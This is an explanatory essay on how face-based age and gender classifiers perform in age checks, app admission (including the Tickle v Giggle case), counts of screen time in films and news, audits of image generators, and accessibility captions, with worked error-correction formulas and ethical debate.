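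Enforcing a minimum age of 16 is much harder than Challenge 25, because the rule has to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. On good photographs of people aged 14 to 17, the average error of Yoti's program was 1.6 years for boys and 3.1 for girls. On webcam pictures, it was 3.0 years for boys and 5.0 for girls. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 3 years, as in the worked example, a threshold of 16 would admit 37 percent of people who have just turned 15. It would also reject a quarter of people who have just turned 18 and 9 percent of 20-year-olds.

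A seven-year buffer would solve the problem of the 15-year-olds but send most people under 23 to another check. Some of them would be 16- and 17-year-olds, who are less likely than adults to have a passport, a driving licence or a credit card. Platforms can avoid many checks by using information they already have. For instance, an account opened 16 years ago is unlikely to belong to a 15-year-old.

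Such inferences can also be wrong, so users need a way to appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets users it has wrongly taken for under 16 send Yoti either a video selfie or an identity document. The selfie helps if only the user's account looked like a teenager's, but a user whose face also looks like a teenager's will probably need the document.

Since July 2025, sites that show pornography in the United Kingdom have had to use "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts facial age estimation, along with methods such as photo identification and credit card checks. The legal age here is 18, so a buffer of several years is more practical, and an adult who is blocked is more likely to have other proof of age.

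Using identity documents as a fallback has its own risks. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent many of these documents to appeal decisions about their age. An adult who looked too young to pass a face check could thus lose the privacy that the check was meant to protect.

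### A threshold for women

A gender classifier can control entry in the same way, with a score in place of an estimated age. NIST tested this use more than a decade ago. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, ran software from five companies and a university on visa photographs and mug shots. Most of the programs returned a score between 0 for male and 1 for female. For a women's locker room, an operator would choose a threshold on this score and weigh two error rates:

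false female rate = men at or above the threshold / all men

false male rate = women below the threshold / all women

With the threshold set to let through 1 percent of men, the most accurate program, from the Japanese company NEC, rejected 10 percent of women. The other programs with usable scores rejected 13 to 31 percent.

Ngan and Grother describe this setting as ensuring that 99 percent of the people who enter are female. But the share depends on who tries to get in:

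| Women who try | Men who try | Women admitted | Men admitted | Share of women among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |

In every row, the software turns away 100 women. If few men try to enter, that is a lot of women to exclude to keep out a handful of men. When 100 men try to enter, the check raises the share of women inside from 91 to 99.9 percent, but it still rejects more women than men.

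Older women are more likely to be among the tenth who are rejected. At its ordinary setting, NEC's program misclassified 3 percent of women aged 21 to 30 as male, but 16 percent of those aged 71 to 80. Four of the nine programs misclassified more than half of the women over 80. Ngan and Grother suggest lowering the threshold for people who look older, which would make the guess about gender depend on a guess about age from the same face.

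These figures are old, and gender classifiers have improved a great deal since. The trade-off remains, however, and an operator can also set the threshold the other way, to avoid rejecting women while admitting more men, as the Australian app Giggle for Girls did.

### *Tickle v Giggle*

Sall Grover founded Giggle as a social network for women only. To join, a user took a selfie, which classification software assessed. The company had set the software to let in doubtful faces rather than risk turning women away, and a person could look at the selfies afterwards.

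Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, sent in her selfie in February 2021, and the software admitted her. Later that year a person reviewed the same selfie, decided it showed a man and removed her from the app. Tickle sued Grover and the company under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, which prohibits discrimination based on gender identity. The Act defines gender identity to include a person's gender-related appearance and mannerisms, whatever their sex at birth.

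The two sides disagreed about what sex is. Grover and Giggle argued that it is biological, settled at birth and unchangeable. On this view Tickle is male, and an app for women could exclude her as it would any other man. Tickle argued that she is a woman and that her sex is female. She had undergone surgery and lived as a woman, and her Queensland birth certificate recorded her as female.

In August 2024 Justice Robert Bromwich of the Federal Court ruled for Tickle. He held that sex, in its ordinary meaning today, can change and is not necessarily binary. He found indirect discrimination, where a rule applied to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. Here the rule was that users had to look like cisgender women. The evidence did not establish that Giggle had removed Tickle because of her gender identity, so he rejected the claim of direct discrimination. He awarded her A$10,000.

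Both sides appealed. In May 2026 the Full Court of the Federal Court found that Giggle had directly discriminated against Tickle by treating her less favourably because of her gender-related appearance, and awarded her A$20,000. The High Court refused leave to appeal in September 2026, so the Full Court's decision stands.

The courts' answer binds Australian operators, but whether or not it is right, the software did not measure what Giggle meant by sex. A selfie doesn't show chromosomes or the sex recorded at birth, and the classifiers in Scheuerman and colleagues' Instagram test labelled most photographs of trans women "female".

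The software also did not measure what, in Tickle's view, made her a woman. It had no access to her birth certificate, her medical history or her sense of herself. It might have rejected her if she had cut her hair or stood in worse light, and nothing she relied on in court would have changed. The fact that it admitted her is therefore not evidence for her view of sex, and a rejection would not have been evidence for Grover's.

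The reviewer had the same limitation, and could form a second opinion about Tickle's appearance from the selfie but learn nothing else about her. The decision was right by Giggle's criterion and wrong by Tickle's, but either way the reviewer made it by judging a face. The same reviewer would presumably have kept a transgender woman with more typically feminine features, and might have removed a woman with a strong jaw who had always been female by any definition. The Full Court's finding fits these facts closely, because the reviewer had only appearance to go on.

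A stricter threshold would not have helped Giggle much. It would have excluded more transgender women, but also more of the women the app was for, while still admitting any transgender woman with a high enough score. Giggle could have applied Tickle's criterion by asking users their gender, or a legal criterion by asking for a birth certificate.

If age-check software stops a 22-year-old, they can show a passport, and both sides accept that the date of birth settles their age. By contrast, Giggle argued that Tickle was male even though her birth certificate recorded her as female.

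## Counting people by gender and age in films, television and generated images

A researcher who wants to know women's share of screen time in a film needs an accurate total. A program can misclassify some faces and still provide one, because mistaking a woman for a man may be offset by mistaking a man for a woman. Using predictions to estimate totals is called imputation. An app that admits only women needs to be right about each person, since a woman it mistakes for a man can't get in.

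Such research is also usually meant to measure appearance. A child who watches a hospital drama sees that the surgeons look like men and the nurses like women, and her conclusions don't depend on how the actors identify. When a woman plays a boy, recording her own gender would even be wrong. Annotators' labels are a good standard for what viewers see, though a poor substitute for asking people their gender. But measuring how often transgender actors find work requires data on identity, and measuring how often actresses over 50 find work requires birth dates.

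### From frames to shares of screen time

*Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV News* (Hong, Crichton and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of counting to almost everything that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC broadcast between January 2010 and July 2019. The collection, at Stanford, contained 244,038 hours of video. Software took one frame every three seconds, or about two frames for a typical news shot. Sampling by time weights each shot by how long viewers see it, whereas taking one frame from each shot would give too much weight to fast-cut scenes.

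A face detector then found 263 million faces in the news programmes, excluding commercials. A classifier gave each face the gender label of the most similar faces among 12,669 that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers call this label "presented gender" and acknowledge that it may differ from a person's gender identity.

The last step is to turn the labels into a share, either of screen time or of faces. Men's faces were on screen 60.2 percent of the time and women's 28.7 percent, so men had 2.1 times as much screen time. By count, there were 178.4 million men's faces and 72.5 million women's, a ratio of 2.5. The ratios differ because three men on a panel count as three faces, but a minute they spend on screen together counts as one minute. Women's share is 32 percent by time and 29 percent by faces, so a reader has to know which measure a headline uses.

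Each step of the count misses some people. In frames that Hong and colleagues checked by hand, the detector had missed about a quarter of the faces, many of them small, blurred, turned away or in a crowd. This changes the measured gender shares if the detector misses a larger proportion of one gender's faces. For example, a detector might find 80 percent of men's faces but only 70 percent of women's. Even if the classifier then makes no mistakes, a film in which 40 percent of the faces are women's will have a measured share of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48) = 37 percent.

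A count of faces also leaves out what viewers hear, so it includes a silent man in the background but misses a woman who narrates a whole documentary off screen. It doesn't show how many characters there are either, because one woman on screen for an hour adds as much screen time as 60 women on screen for a minute each.

### What the counts found

The Geena Davis Institute, a research organisation founded by the actor Geena Davis, was an early user of such software. Its tool, the Geena Davis Inclusion Quotient or GD-IQ, combined Google's machine learning with audio and video analysis from the University of Southern California to measure both screen time and speaking time. The institute's *Geena Davis Inclusion Quotient (GD-IQ) First Report* (2016) covered the 200 top-grossing non-animated films of 2014 and 2015. According to the institute's *Reel Truth*, male characters in the top 100 films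 of 2015 had twice as much screen time as female characters and spoke twice as often. The gap in screen time was wider in films with a male lead.

Some later results were more balanced. USC Viterbi's *If She Can See It, She Can Be It* reports that a GD-IQ analysis found gender parity among the leading characters of the 50 most popular children's television programmes. The institute and Google have since studied 12 years of scripted television. Google's *Using AI to study 12 years of representation in TV* calls the gender, skin tone and age it measures "visually presenting attributes". In cable news, men had 2.4 times as much screen time as women in 2010 and 1.9 times as much in 2019.

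In *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020) estimated the female face ratio, the percentage of a film's detected faces that are women's, for 3,776 films released between 1985 and 2019. They sampled one frame every two seconds, which gave them 12.4 million images and almost 10 million faces. The average ratio was 34.5 percent. It rose from 27 percent for films released between 1985 and 1998 to 44.9 percent for those from 2014 to 2019.

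That rise is surprising, because earlier counts of speaking characters had found little change. Mazières and colleagues suggest two explanations. They chose films that were popular on a file-sharing network and had detailed entries on IMDb, whereas most other researchers had used box-office hits. Women may also appear more often without having bigger parts. The Bechdel test, which a film passes if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man, gives some support to the second explanation. The share of these films that passed rose from 51 to 60 percent, about half as many percentage points as the face ratio.

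The software's errors are a third possible explanation. Mazières and colleagues asked people at their research centre to check 1,000 frames, each from a different film and with one detected face. The software was right about 65 percent of the faces it labelled female and 84.5 percent of those it labelled male. The published ratios include a correction for these errors, calculated separately for each period. If about 250 of the checked frames came from each of the four periods, chance could shift a period's average by about five points either way, which is too little to explain a rise of 18 points.

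Taka and colleagues turned their CLIP-based classifier, which matched 96 percent of FairFace's gender labels but only 60 percent of its age groups, into a tool for films that also counts age. Instead of choosing among nine age groups, the tool adds up the scores of all the groups below 50 and all those above, and picks the larger total. These are the results for three films:

| Film | Faces | Labelled female | Labelled over 50 |
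|---|---|---|---|
| *Mamma Mia!* (2008) | 6,841 | 68% | 13% |
| *The Best Exotic Marigold Hotel* (2011) | 2,723 | 67% | 46% |
| *Black Panther* (2018) | 2,677 | 27% | 9% |

The researchers showed charts of these results to 30 people without naming the films. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants' average confidence was 3.3 in the gender labels and 2.6 in the age labels. The age labels were indeed less accurate, although the participants had not seen the accuracy figures. One participant doubted that software could recognise age at all in an industry with so much plastic surgery.

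Understanding the charts was harder. When asked what "Female 27%" meant, 19 of the 30 correctly answered that it was a share of on-screen appearances. Seven thought it was a share of the cast and four a share of the characters. Another participant objected that a horror film may show many women only because they are being tortured and murdered. The count would look good however much the classifier improved.

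### Correcting for wrong labels

A researcher who knows how often a classifier makes mistakes can correct the total without finding out which labels are wrong. Let p be women's true share of the faces, s the share of women's faces that get the label "female", and f the share of men's faces that get it by mistake. The classifier then reports a female share of

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of women and 97 percent of men correctly, so that s = 0.90 and f = 0.03. If 40 percent of the faces are women's, it reports

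q = 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.378

The report is 2.2 points too low because the classifier misses 40 women in every 1,000 faces and adds only 18 men. Solving the first equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.378 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.40

The correction is small for a good classifier and does not change the main findings. If this classifier had assigned a third of screen time to women, as in the institute's study, the corrected share would be 35 percent.

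Hong and colleagues checked 6,000 faces by hand and found that their classifier had labelled 93.8 percent of the women and 98.8 percent of the men correctly. With these rates, the formula raises women's share of all faces from 28.9 to 29.9 percent. Hong and colleagues used a different correction. About 2.8 percent of the "male" labels in the sample were wrong, and about the same percentage of the "female" ones, so they moved the same fractions of all male and female labels to the other gender. They report that women's share is 30.4 percent, but their own figures give 30.1. They apparently counted a million women too many.

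A third method is to add the error found in the sample to the total. The classifier labelled 30.4 percent of the 6,000 faces female and the people checking them labelled 31.5 percent female, so the corrected share is 28.9 + 1.1 = 30.0 percent. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (Bamman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to correct estimates of how common close-ups and long shots are.

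| Method | Women's share of faces in cable news |
|---|---|
| Classifier's labels without correction | 28.9% |
| Formula with s and f | 29.9% |
| Adding the error found in the sample | 30.0% |
| Moving wrong labels to the other column | 30.1% |
| Hand count of the 6,000 faces | 31.5% |

The three corrected estimates agree closely, but all are lower than the hand count, which has a margin of error of 1.2 points. Mistakes by the classifier can't explain the difference, since the classifier also found more women in the sample than in the full collection. The sample may have included commercials, or it may just have been unusual.

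Moving wrong labels to the other column works for the collection that the sample came from, but it can go badly wrong for a single film. For 2014 to 2019, Mazières and colleagues found that about 78 percent of labels were right for both genders. With their formula, the corrected ratio for a film is then

0.22 + 0.56 × (share of faces labelled female)

The formula would give a film with only men a female share of at least 22 percent. It assumes that 78 percent of "female" labels are right in every film, but in an all-male film none of them are. The error rates s and f don't have this problem, because they describe how the software labels a woman's or a man's face and don't depend on how many of each there are. The correction's fixed percentages make films look more alike than they are. The highest ratio in the collection was 68 percent, for *Bad Moms* (2016), which implies that the software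 had labelled about 82 percent of its faces female.

Classifier errors distort small shares the most. Hoque, Fatima and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating gender portrayal in Bangladeshi TV*, found that women had more screen time than men in advertisements but much less in political talk shows. Their classifier correctly labelled 89 percent of 1,000 faces from the same kind of footage. If it was equally accurate for men and women, it would report about 11 percent women in a talk show that had none. Correcting a small share can also give an impossible result. If the classifier in the worked example reports 1 percent women in a programme, the formula returns minus 2 percent. This probably means that the programme had few or no women and that the error rate for men was lower than usual.

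A weak classifier makes every correction less certain because the formula divides by s − f. Any chance error in the reported share doubles in the corrected share if s − f is 0.5, compared with an increase of about 15% if it is 0.87.

### When the errors differ between groups

The formula assumes that s and f are the same for everyone in the count. Suppose a researcher wants to know women's share of the faces over 60, and the true share is again 40 percent. If the classifier labels only 75 percent of older women correctly, it reports

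q = 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.318

The researcher, who knows only the overall rate of 90 percent, calculates (0.318 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 33 percent. This result suggests that women's share falls with age, although it stays the same in this example. With the correct value of s, the formula gives (0.318 − 0.03) / 0.72 = 40 percent.

This is a realistic danger, because even the best gender classifier in NIST's 2015 tests made far more errors on older women than on younger ones. The shortage of older women on screen is one of the things researchers, including Taka and colleagues, most want to measure, and a classifier that misses older women will seem to confirm that shortage in any collection of films.

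Their chart for *Black Panther* showed no women over 50. Angela Bassett, who plays the hero's mother, was 59 when the film came out. If most viewers would guess that she was under 50, the chart describes what they saw, but it would still be wrong as evidence about work for older actresses.

Errors about age can also cancel out, so that the total is nearly right even though many of the labels are wrong. Suppose 10 percent of the faces in a film belong to people over 50, and a classifier labels 60 percent of them correctly but also labels 5 percent of the younger faces as over 50. The measured share is 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 percent, close to the true 10 percent. But more than 40 percent of the faces labelled "over 50" belong to younger people, so any other statistic about this group, such as the share who are women, would be based largely on the wrong people.

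Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Mazières and colleagues found that their software overestimated women's presence more in older films than in recent ones. They were right to calculate a separate correction for each period, because a single correction for all 35 years would have hidden part of the rise in women's share. Hong and colleagues warn that their correction might not hold for a single programme or channel, and they report uncorrected figures in the main part of their paper.

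A large sample does not average out errors that a classifier repeats on the same person. Women were on screen for about 50,000 hours of the cable news in Hong and colleagues' collection. If the classifier consistently classified one woman with 1,000 hours on screen as a man, the measured total for women would fall by 2 percent. A few presenters have that much screen time, and the effect would be far larger in a count for one channel in one year.

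### Averaging scores instead of counting labels

Much of the error arises when a program turns a score into a label. If 100 faces each have a "female" score of 0.40, a program with a threshold of 0.5 labels all of them male. If the scores are calibrated, about 40 of the faces are women's. Adding up the scores gets this right:

| Faces | "Female" score | Women counted from labels | Women estimated from scores |
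|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.95 | 300 | 285 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0 | 120 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | | 300 | 425 |

The scores have to be calibrated for the films being studied, so a researcher still needs some hand-labelled faces from them. Quantification means estimating how common a category is without relying on individual labels. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses it to check whether software treats groups equally.

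Scores can also help with comparisons between groups, such as whether women get fewer close-ups than men. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when scores help, in the context of lending in the United States. Companies there often can't ask applicants for their race, so regulators estimate it from surnames and addresses. One such estimate supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

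In their first example, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. In the rich neighbourhood, 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poor one, 30 belong to group A and 70 to group B. A bank approves every loan in the rich neighbourhood and none in the poor one, so it approves 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, a gap of 40 points. A regulator who labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B finds a gap of 100 points. If the regulator instead counts each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B, and the reverse in the poor one, the estimated gap is exactly 40 points.

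The weights work here because the bank treats neighbours alike. In the second example, the bank slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 80 percent of B and 70 percent of A in the rich one, and 30 percent of B and 20 percent of A in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of A, because more of A live in the rich neighbourhood. The weights are no longer exact, but their estimate of 18 points is much closer than the 46 points that labels give.

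Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. Labels overstated the racial gaps in approval, and weights understated them. Raising the confidence threshold for labels from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 percent. It also exaggerated the gaps further, because the applicants who still had a label tended to live in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone belongs to one group, and people in those neighbourhoods aren't typical of that group.

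In a film, the outcome could be whether a person gets a close-up, and the evidence could be their face. If directors choose whom to show up close by looks alone, and the classifier has access to the same looks, people with equal scores get equal treatment and the weights are exact. The weights will be inaccurate if writers give better parts to characters they think of as men, whatever the actors look like. The method therefore works best when the discrimination itself depends on perceived gender.

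### Looking up the actor

Films have credits, so researchers can also identify the actors and look up their gender. Bamman and colleagues did this for 5,205 films shown between 1922 and 2025 in their study of camera distance. Software compares each detected face with IMDb photographs of the film's cast, then takes the matching actor's gender from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. The method comes from *Measuring diversity in Hollywood through the large-scale computational analysis of film* (Bamman, Samberg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of live-action films.

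Looking up actors in Wikidata avoids some errors that face classifiers make. An actress who gets a crew cut for a role is still recorded as a woman, as long as the software recognises her. Wikidata also has entries for nonbinary and genderfluid people, whom a binary classifier always gets wrong. Because Bamman and colleagues use yearly copies of the database, an actor who came out as a trans man in 2020 can count as a woman in a film from 2015 and as a man in one from 2022. This probably matches what audiences knew at the time.

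However, the copies only go back to 2014, so an actor who transitioned in 2010 may count as a man even in a film from 1995. The method also records the actor's gender, not the character's. It identifies people well, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken identities. The comparison of men and women uses only frames with exactly one recognised actor, so it leaves out extras and most conversations in which both people are visible.

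Within these limits, Bamman and colleagues found that women appeared in medium close-ups, which show a person from the shoulders up, 20 percent more often than men did, a difference of about five percentage points that persisted throughout the century. Mazières and colleagues, who used a face classifier, found practically no difference in the size of men's and women's faces in films from 2014 to 2019. Wrong labels make the two groups look more alike by mixing them. If 22 percent of labels were wrong in each group, a difference in average size would shrink to 56 percent of its true value. But the typical sizes differed by only 0.03 percent of the frame, with men's faces slightly larger, so mixing alone can't explain the disagreement. The choice of frames probably matters more, as does the slight difference between measuring shot type and measuring face size.

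Television news has no cast lists, so recognition software has to match faces against everyone in its database, which makes errors more likely. Amazon's celebrity recognition service gave Hong and colleagues 162,307 names, mostly of people who didn't appear in the footage. Among names with 10 to 15 minutes of screen time, 80 percent belonged to lookalikes of the people on screen, often foreign musicians or athletes. Names with at least 10 hours were about 97 percent reliable, but there were only 1,260 of them, covering 47 percent of the faces. The researchers had no reliable names to look up for the other faces, which included most guests and passers-by.

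Records are especially useful for age. Hong and colleagues found birth dates for the news presenters and calculated that their average age on screen rose from 48.2 to 51.0 years over the decade. The women were 6.3 years younger than the men on average. A face-based estimate could easily have missed a rise of less than three years, because most classifiers underestimate older people's ages.

In *On-Screen Inertia*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026) counted the casts and crews of 76,815 American films from 1900 to 2024 without using pictures. They calculated ages from birth dates and found that actresses started their careers about five and a half years younger than actors and ended them about seven years younger. They had no record of most people's gender, so they used a program to predict it from first names, which the audience may never learn. They discarded names that their programs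 classified with low confidence. This probably removed more people from racial minorities, because the training data contained fewer of their names.

Credits also give some indication of the size of a part. Relative to their numbers, women were about as likely as men to have top billing, but they were overrepresented in positions 2 to 11 and underrepresented further down. In films with a male star, actresses shared a larger proportion of their scenes with him than other actors did. A face count would count an appearance as the star's girlfriend the same as an appearance as the star.

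### Animated characters

Looking up the actor's gender can give the wrong gender for a cartoon character. Nancy Cartwright, a woman, voices Bart Simpson, whom everyone in the film calls a boy. A face classifier would not do much better, since even viewers can't tell a cartoon reindeer's gender from its face. They go by its voice, its name and whether the other characters call it "he" or "she".

In *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) combined two sources to classify characters by gender in 224 popular films, from *Snow White* (1937) to releases of 2025. They started with the voice actor's gender on Wikidata, then counted the pronouns on each character's page in Fandom's fan encyclopedias. If a page never used "he", it had to use "she" at least seven times for the character to count as female. The researchers resolved disagreements between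 the two sources by hand.

The researchers also had to find the characters first. A detector trained on photographs of people scored 41 out of 100 on frames from animated films, compared with 83 after training on cartoon faces. People then sorted the faces into a cast list for each film, because IMDb's photographs show the voice actors, not the characters.

Male characters had about three times as much screen time as female ones, much like in live-action films. Women and girls had a larger share among human characters than in live-action films, but the male majority among animals, machines and monsters was even greater than among live-action actors. Filmmakers didn't have to make these nonhuman characters male, and the overall figure doesn't show how often they did.

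The count covers only speaking roles, so it leaves out Sven, the reindeer in *Frozen*. Fans described just one character as nonbinary, Lake Ripple in *Elemental* (2023). That is a finding about these films, because fans could have recorded more such characters on their pages. A binary face classifier would have found none in any film, because it can only label a face male or female.

### Generated images

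An image generator given the prompt "a photo of a doctor" produces a picture of a person who doesn't exist. This person has no gender identity, birth certificate or date of birth, so a label can't be wrong about any of them. Dong and Wang point out that only aspects such as perceived gender remain, and that nobody in the picture can be misgendered. This changes if the picture is meant to show a real person.

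Researchers who audit image generators typically ask for many pictures of each occupation and compare how many look like men or women. The doctors and managers mostly look like men, and the nurses and secretaries mostly look like women. Researchers can count them with an ordinary gender classifier. They can also group pictures by similarity and see which reference group each new one is closest to, which Dong and Wang consider slightly less objectionable. This avoids labeling every picture "male" or "female", although the researchers still have to decide what the groups represent.

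A label can still be wrong about how a picture looks to people, and such errors may imitate the very bias that the audit is looking for. Suppose a generator is perfectly balanced, so that half of its managers and half of its nurses look like women to human viewers. The managers wear suits and short hair, and the classifier recognises only 75 percent of the women among them and 97 percent of the men. In the pictures of nurses, it recognises 98 percent of the women but only 85 percent of the men. It then reports the following shares of women:

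managers: 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.50 = 39 percent

nurses: 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 56.5 percent

The audit would find a gap of 17.5 points between two occupations that the generator treats equally. The numbers are invented, but classifiers can learn shortcuts from clothes and objects, and DeepFace mislabelled most of the generated "unhappy" female faces. An auditor who used DeepFace on pictures of tired nurses could report a shortage of women that viewers would not see in the pictures.

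To prevent this, auditors need to have people label a sample of pictures for each occupation, and then correct each occupation's counts using the classifier's error rates for that occupation. The prompt can't serve as the label, because a request for "a female manager" doesn't guarantee a picture that looks like one. If several people label each picture, auditors can also report how many figures look androgynous instead of forcing them into two groups. This is practical for most audits, because a few hundred pictures per occupation are enough to detect a large bias. With so few, auditors could skip the classifier and have people label them all.

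### Whether to predict gender at all

Even if the totals are accurate, it may be wrong to produce them this way. Dong and Wang argue that predicting gender is always illegitimate to some degree but can still yield valid measurements. By "illegitimate" they mean that a prediction restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, so it should have no authority over what anyone's gender is. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to. For example, an oppressive state might have a very accurate program for identifying the people it persecutes, but the accuracy wouldn't justify using it.

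Dong and Wang also distinguish two kinds of sexism, following the writer Julia Serano. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity. Oppositional sexism is directed at people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. Counts based on perceived gender can reveal traditional sexism, because much of it depends on how people look to others, but they can't reveal oppositional sexism. In their view, such counts contribute to oppositional sexism by treating gender as something others can read from a face.

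Dong and Wang would therefore allow imputation only if it brings a benefit that researchers can't reasonably get in another way and someone can act on the result. They would also require researchers to predict something narrow, such as "perceived gender in this film", use evidence that actual observers rely on, and report only totals, preferably calculated from scores rather than labels.

Face counts of films do poorly by these standards. The people on screen are real, so they can be misgendered, and audiences judge gender by voices and forms of address as well as faces. One film study that Dong and Wang discuss used the label "androgynous" both when people of several genders were on screen and when the model was uncertain. Dong and Wang suggest that recognising the actors and checking their biographies would probably be more valid, if researchers take the ethical problems of face recognition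 seriously.

Keyes rejects the practice altogether, arguing that a system that defines people's gender without their consent cannot include transgender people and that the idea of one that does is "a contradiction in terms". One reply is that a total, such as "women had 29 percent of the faces", doesn't define any particular person's gender, and a researcher can delete the individual labels after adding them up. People who count by hand also judge gender by appearance, and few would want to give up every such count since the 1950s. Without any counts, a studio that gives men twice as much screen time could deny it.

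But the software can still be used after the labels are discarded. After participants had seen their tool used for harmless charts about films, Taka and colleagues asked how they would use a similar one. One suggested recognising the gender of people in CCTV videos, and another suggested choosing hospital patients' diets. Their answers support the worry that a program built for totals will end up being used to make decisions about individuals. Dong and Wang also acknowledge that a technique developed for imputation can be used for other predictions.

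A complete ban still seems too strong, because it would also cover counts that have no substitute. More than half of the faces in Hong and colleagues' news footage belonged to people outside their list of 1,260, and nobody can ask the people in a crowd at a 2012 rally how they identify. For popular films, though, Dong and Wang's conditions have nearly the same effect as a ban. The main actors' names are in the credits, the 2026 studies show that software can match faces to those names, and many actors have publicly stated their gender.

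## Describing a person in captions, archives and software labels

Wrong labels can cancel out in a count of faces, but not in captions, where each label describes one person. If a picture agency's classifier labels 1,000 women as men and 1,000 men as women, the agency's total for women is still correct, but 2,000 people will be given the wrong gender if it prints those labels as captions.

Captions are also copied more widely than totals. Newspapers reprint them with the pictures, search engines index them, and developers collect captioned pictures to train new models. If the agency later corrects a caption, the copies still have the old one. Readers have little reason to doubt a caption, because captions usually come from someone who was there or asked. They can't tell from "Woman, 45" whether a reporter spoke to her or a program guessed.

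If the agency left out gender and age, people who can't see the picture would miss information that everyone else gets by looking.

### What screen reader users want to know

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. For a picture, it reads the alt text, a description attached to the image, if someone has written one. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, call for text that serves the same purpose as the picture, but they contain little advice on describing people.

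For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, transgender or nonbinary. The interviewees relied on other people's descriptions and were more likely than most people to be misdescribed themselves. Nineteen wanted descriptions of people's appearance when a conversation concerned race, gender or disability. One of them, Blue, had argued online with an activist who told him he was talking to her the way men typically talk to women. He hadn't known she was a woman. Others wanted to know who appears in films and advertisements, or whether anyone in a group was like them.

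They gave less information about themselves than they wanted about others. Among the 21 who described the photographs they posted, 20 regularly mentioned clothing, but only three regularly mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities. Most assumed their friends already knew.

All 25 people wanted describers to ask them which words they use for themselves, or at least check their profile, and then use those words. When that isn't possible, 24 of them preferred visible details, such as hair, skin tone, clothes or a white cane, to labels such as "woman" or "disabled".

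Some of the participants' wishes conflict. A few transgender and nonbinary participants wanted strangers to assume their gender and get it right, because that would affirm who they are. Two thought that a sighted describer who assumes someone's gender should share the assumption with blind readers, who would otherwise miss it. Another worried that naming gender in every caption draws more attention to it than a glance would. A trans man who wants to be described as a man may look just like a nonbinary person who doesn't, so no rule for describing strangers can satisfy both.

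The participants also disagreed about software that automatically describes people's appearance. Six wanted companies to release it and improve it later, nine wanted improvements first, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that describes pictures aloud. It sometimes described Creo as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Another participant, Taylor, explained the basic problem: "Two people who look the same might have different genders".

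Bennett and colleagues recruited mainly through activist groups, so their participants had probably thought about these questions more than most blind people. Later research covers a wider range of users but asks less about identity. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports interviews with 14 visually impaired users of Be My AI, an app released in 2023 that describes users' photographs. One participant complains that the app mistook a hidden ponytail for cropped hair. For another, the app described a short-haired woman as "a person". This description was true but incomplete, though the researchers count it as an inaccuracy.

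A third participant reported that the app had overestimated her daughter's age by a year, which is a smaller error than the best programs in NIST's tests make on average. A fourth objected to "an old woman" for someone with grey hair and suggested "a woman with grey hair". She accepted the gender word but wanted the age word replaced with the evidence for it.

In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), 16 blind and low-vision people kept a diary for two weeks while using an app that describes scenes. The participants rated their trust in its descriptions at 2.43 out of 4. Earlier research cited by Bennett and colleagues, however, found that people rely on such descriptions more than they should. A blind reader can't check a caption against the picture, and one interviewee pointed out that a wrong caption may give her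 a first impression of a photograph that she then has to unlearn.

### Rules for museums, archives and Facebook

Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, compared Facebook's automatic alt text with the guidelines of two American museums:

| Organisation | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Never named | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" |
| Cooper Hewitt, New York | Named if "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | Terms from "baby" to "older person" |
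| Museum of Contemporary Art, Chicago | Named where needed, if "clearly evident and verifiable" | Much the same terms |

Under Cooper Hewitt's "and/or" wording, describers may write "woman" for a portrait of an unknown sitter in a ball gown, while Chicago's describers need some confirmation because its wording is "and".

Facebook built its list of tags from the 200 things that annotators most often found prominent in photographs. It then removed 103 of them, including the gender words, because they were hard to define visually or otherwise unsuitable. The company reasoned that gender is more personal and complex than what a photograph shows, and that a wrong tag could lead a blind user to post an embarrassing comment. But it kept "beard" and "jewelry", from which many readers will guess a gender.

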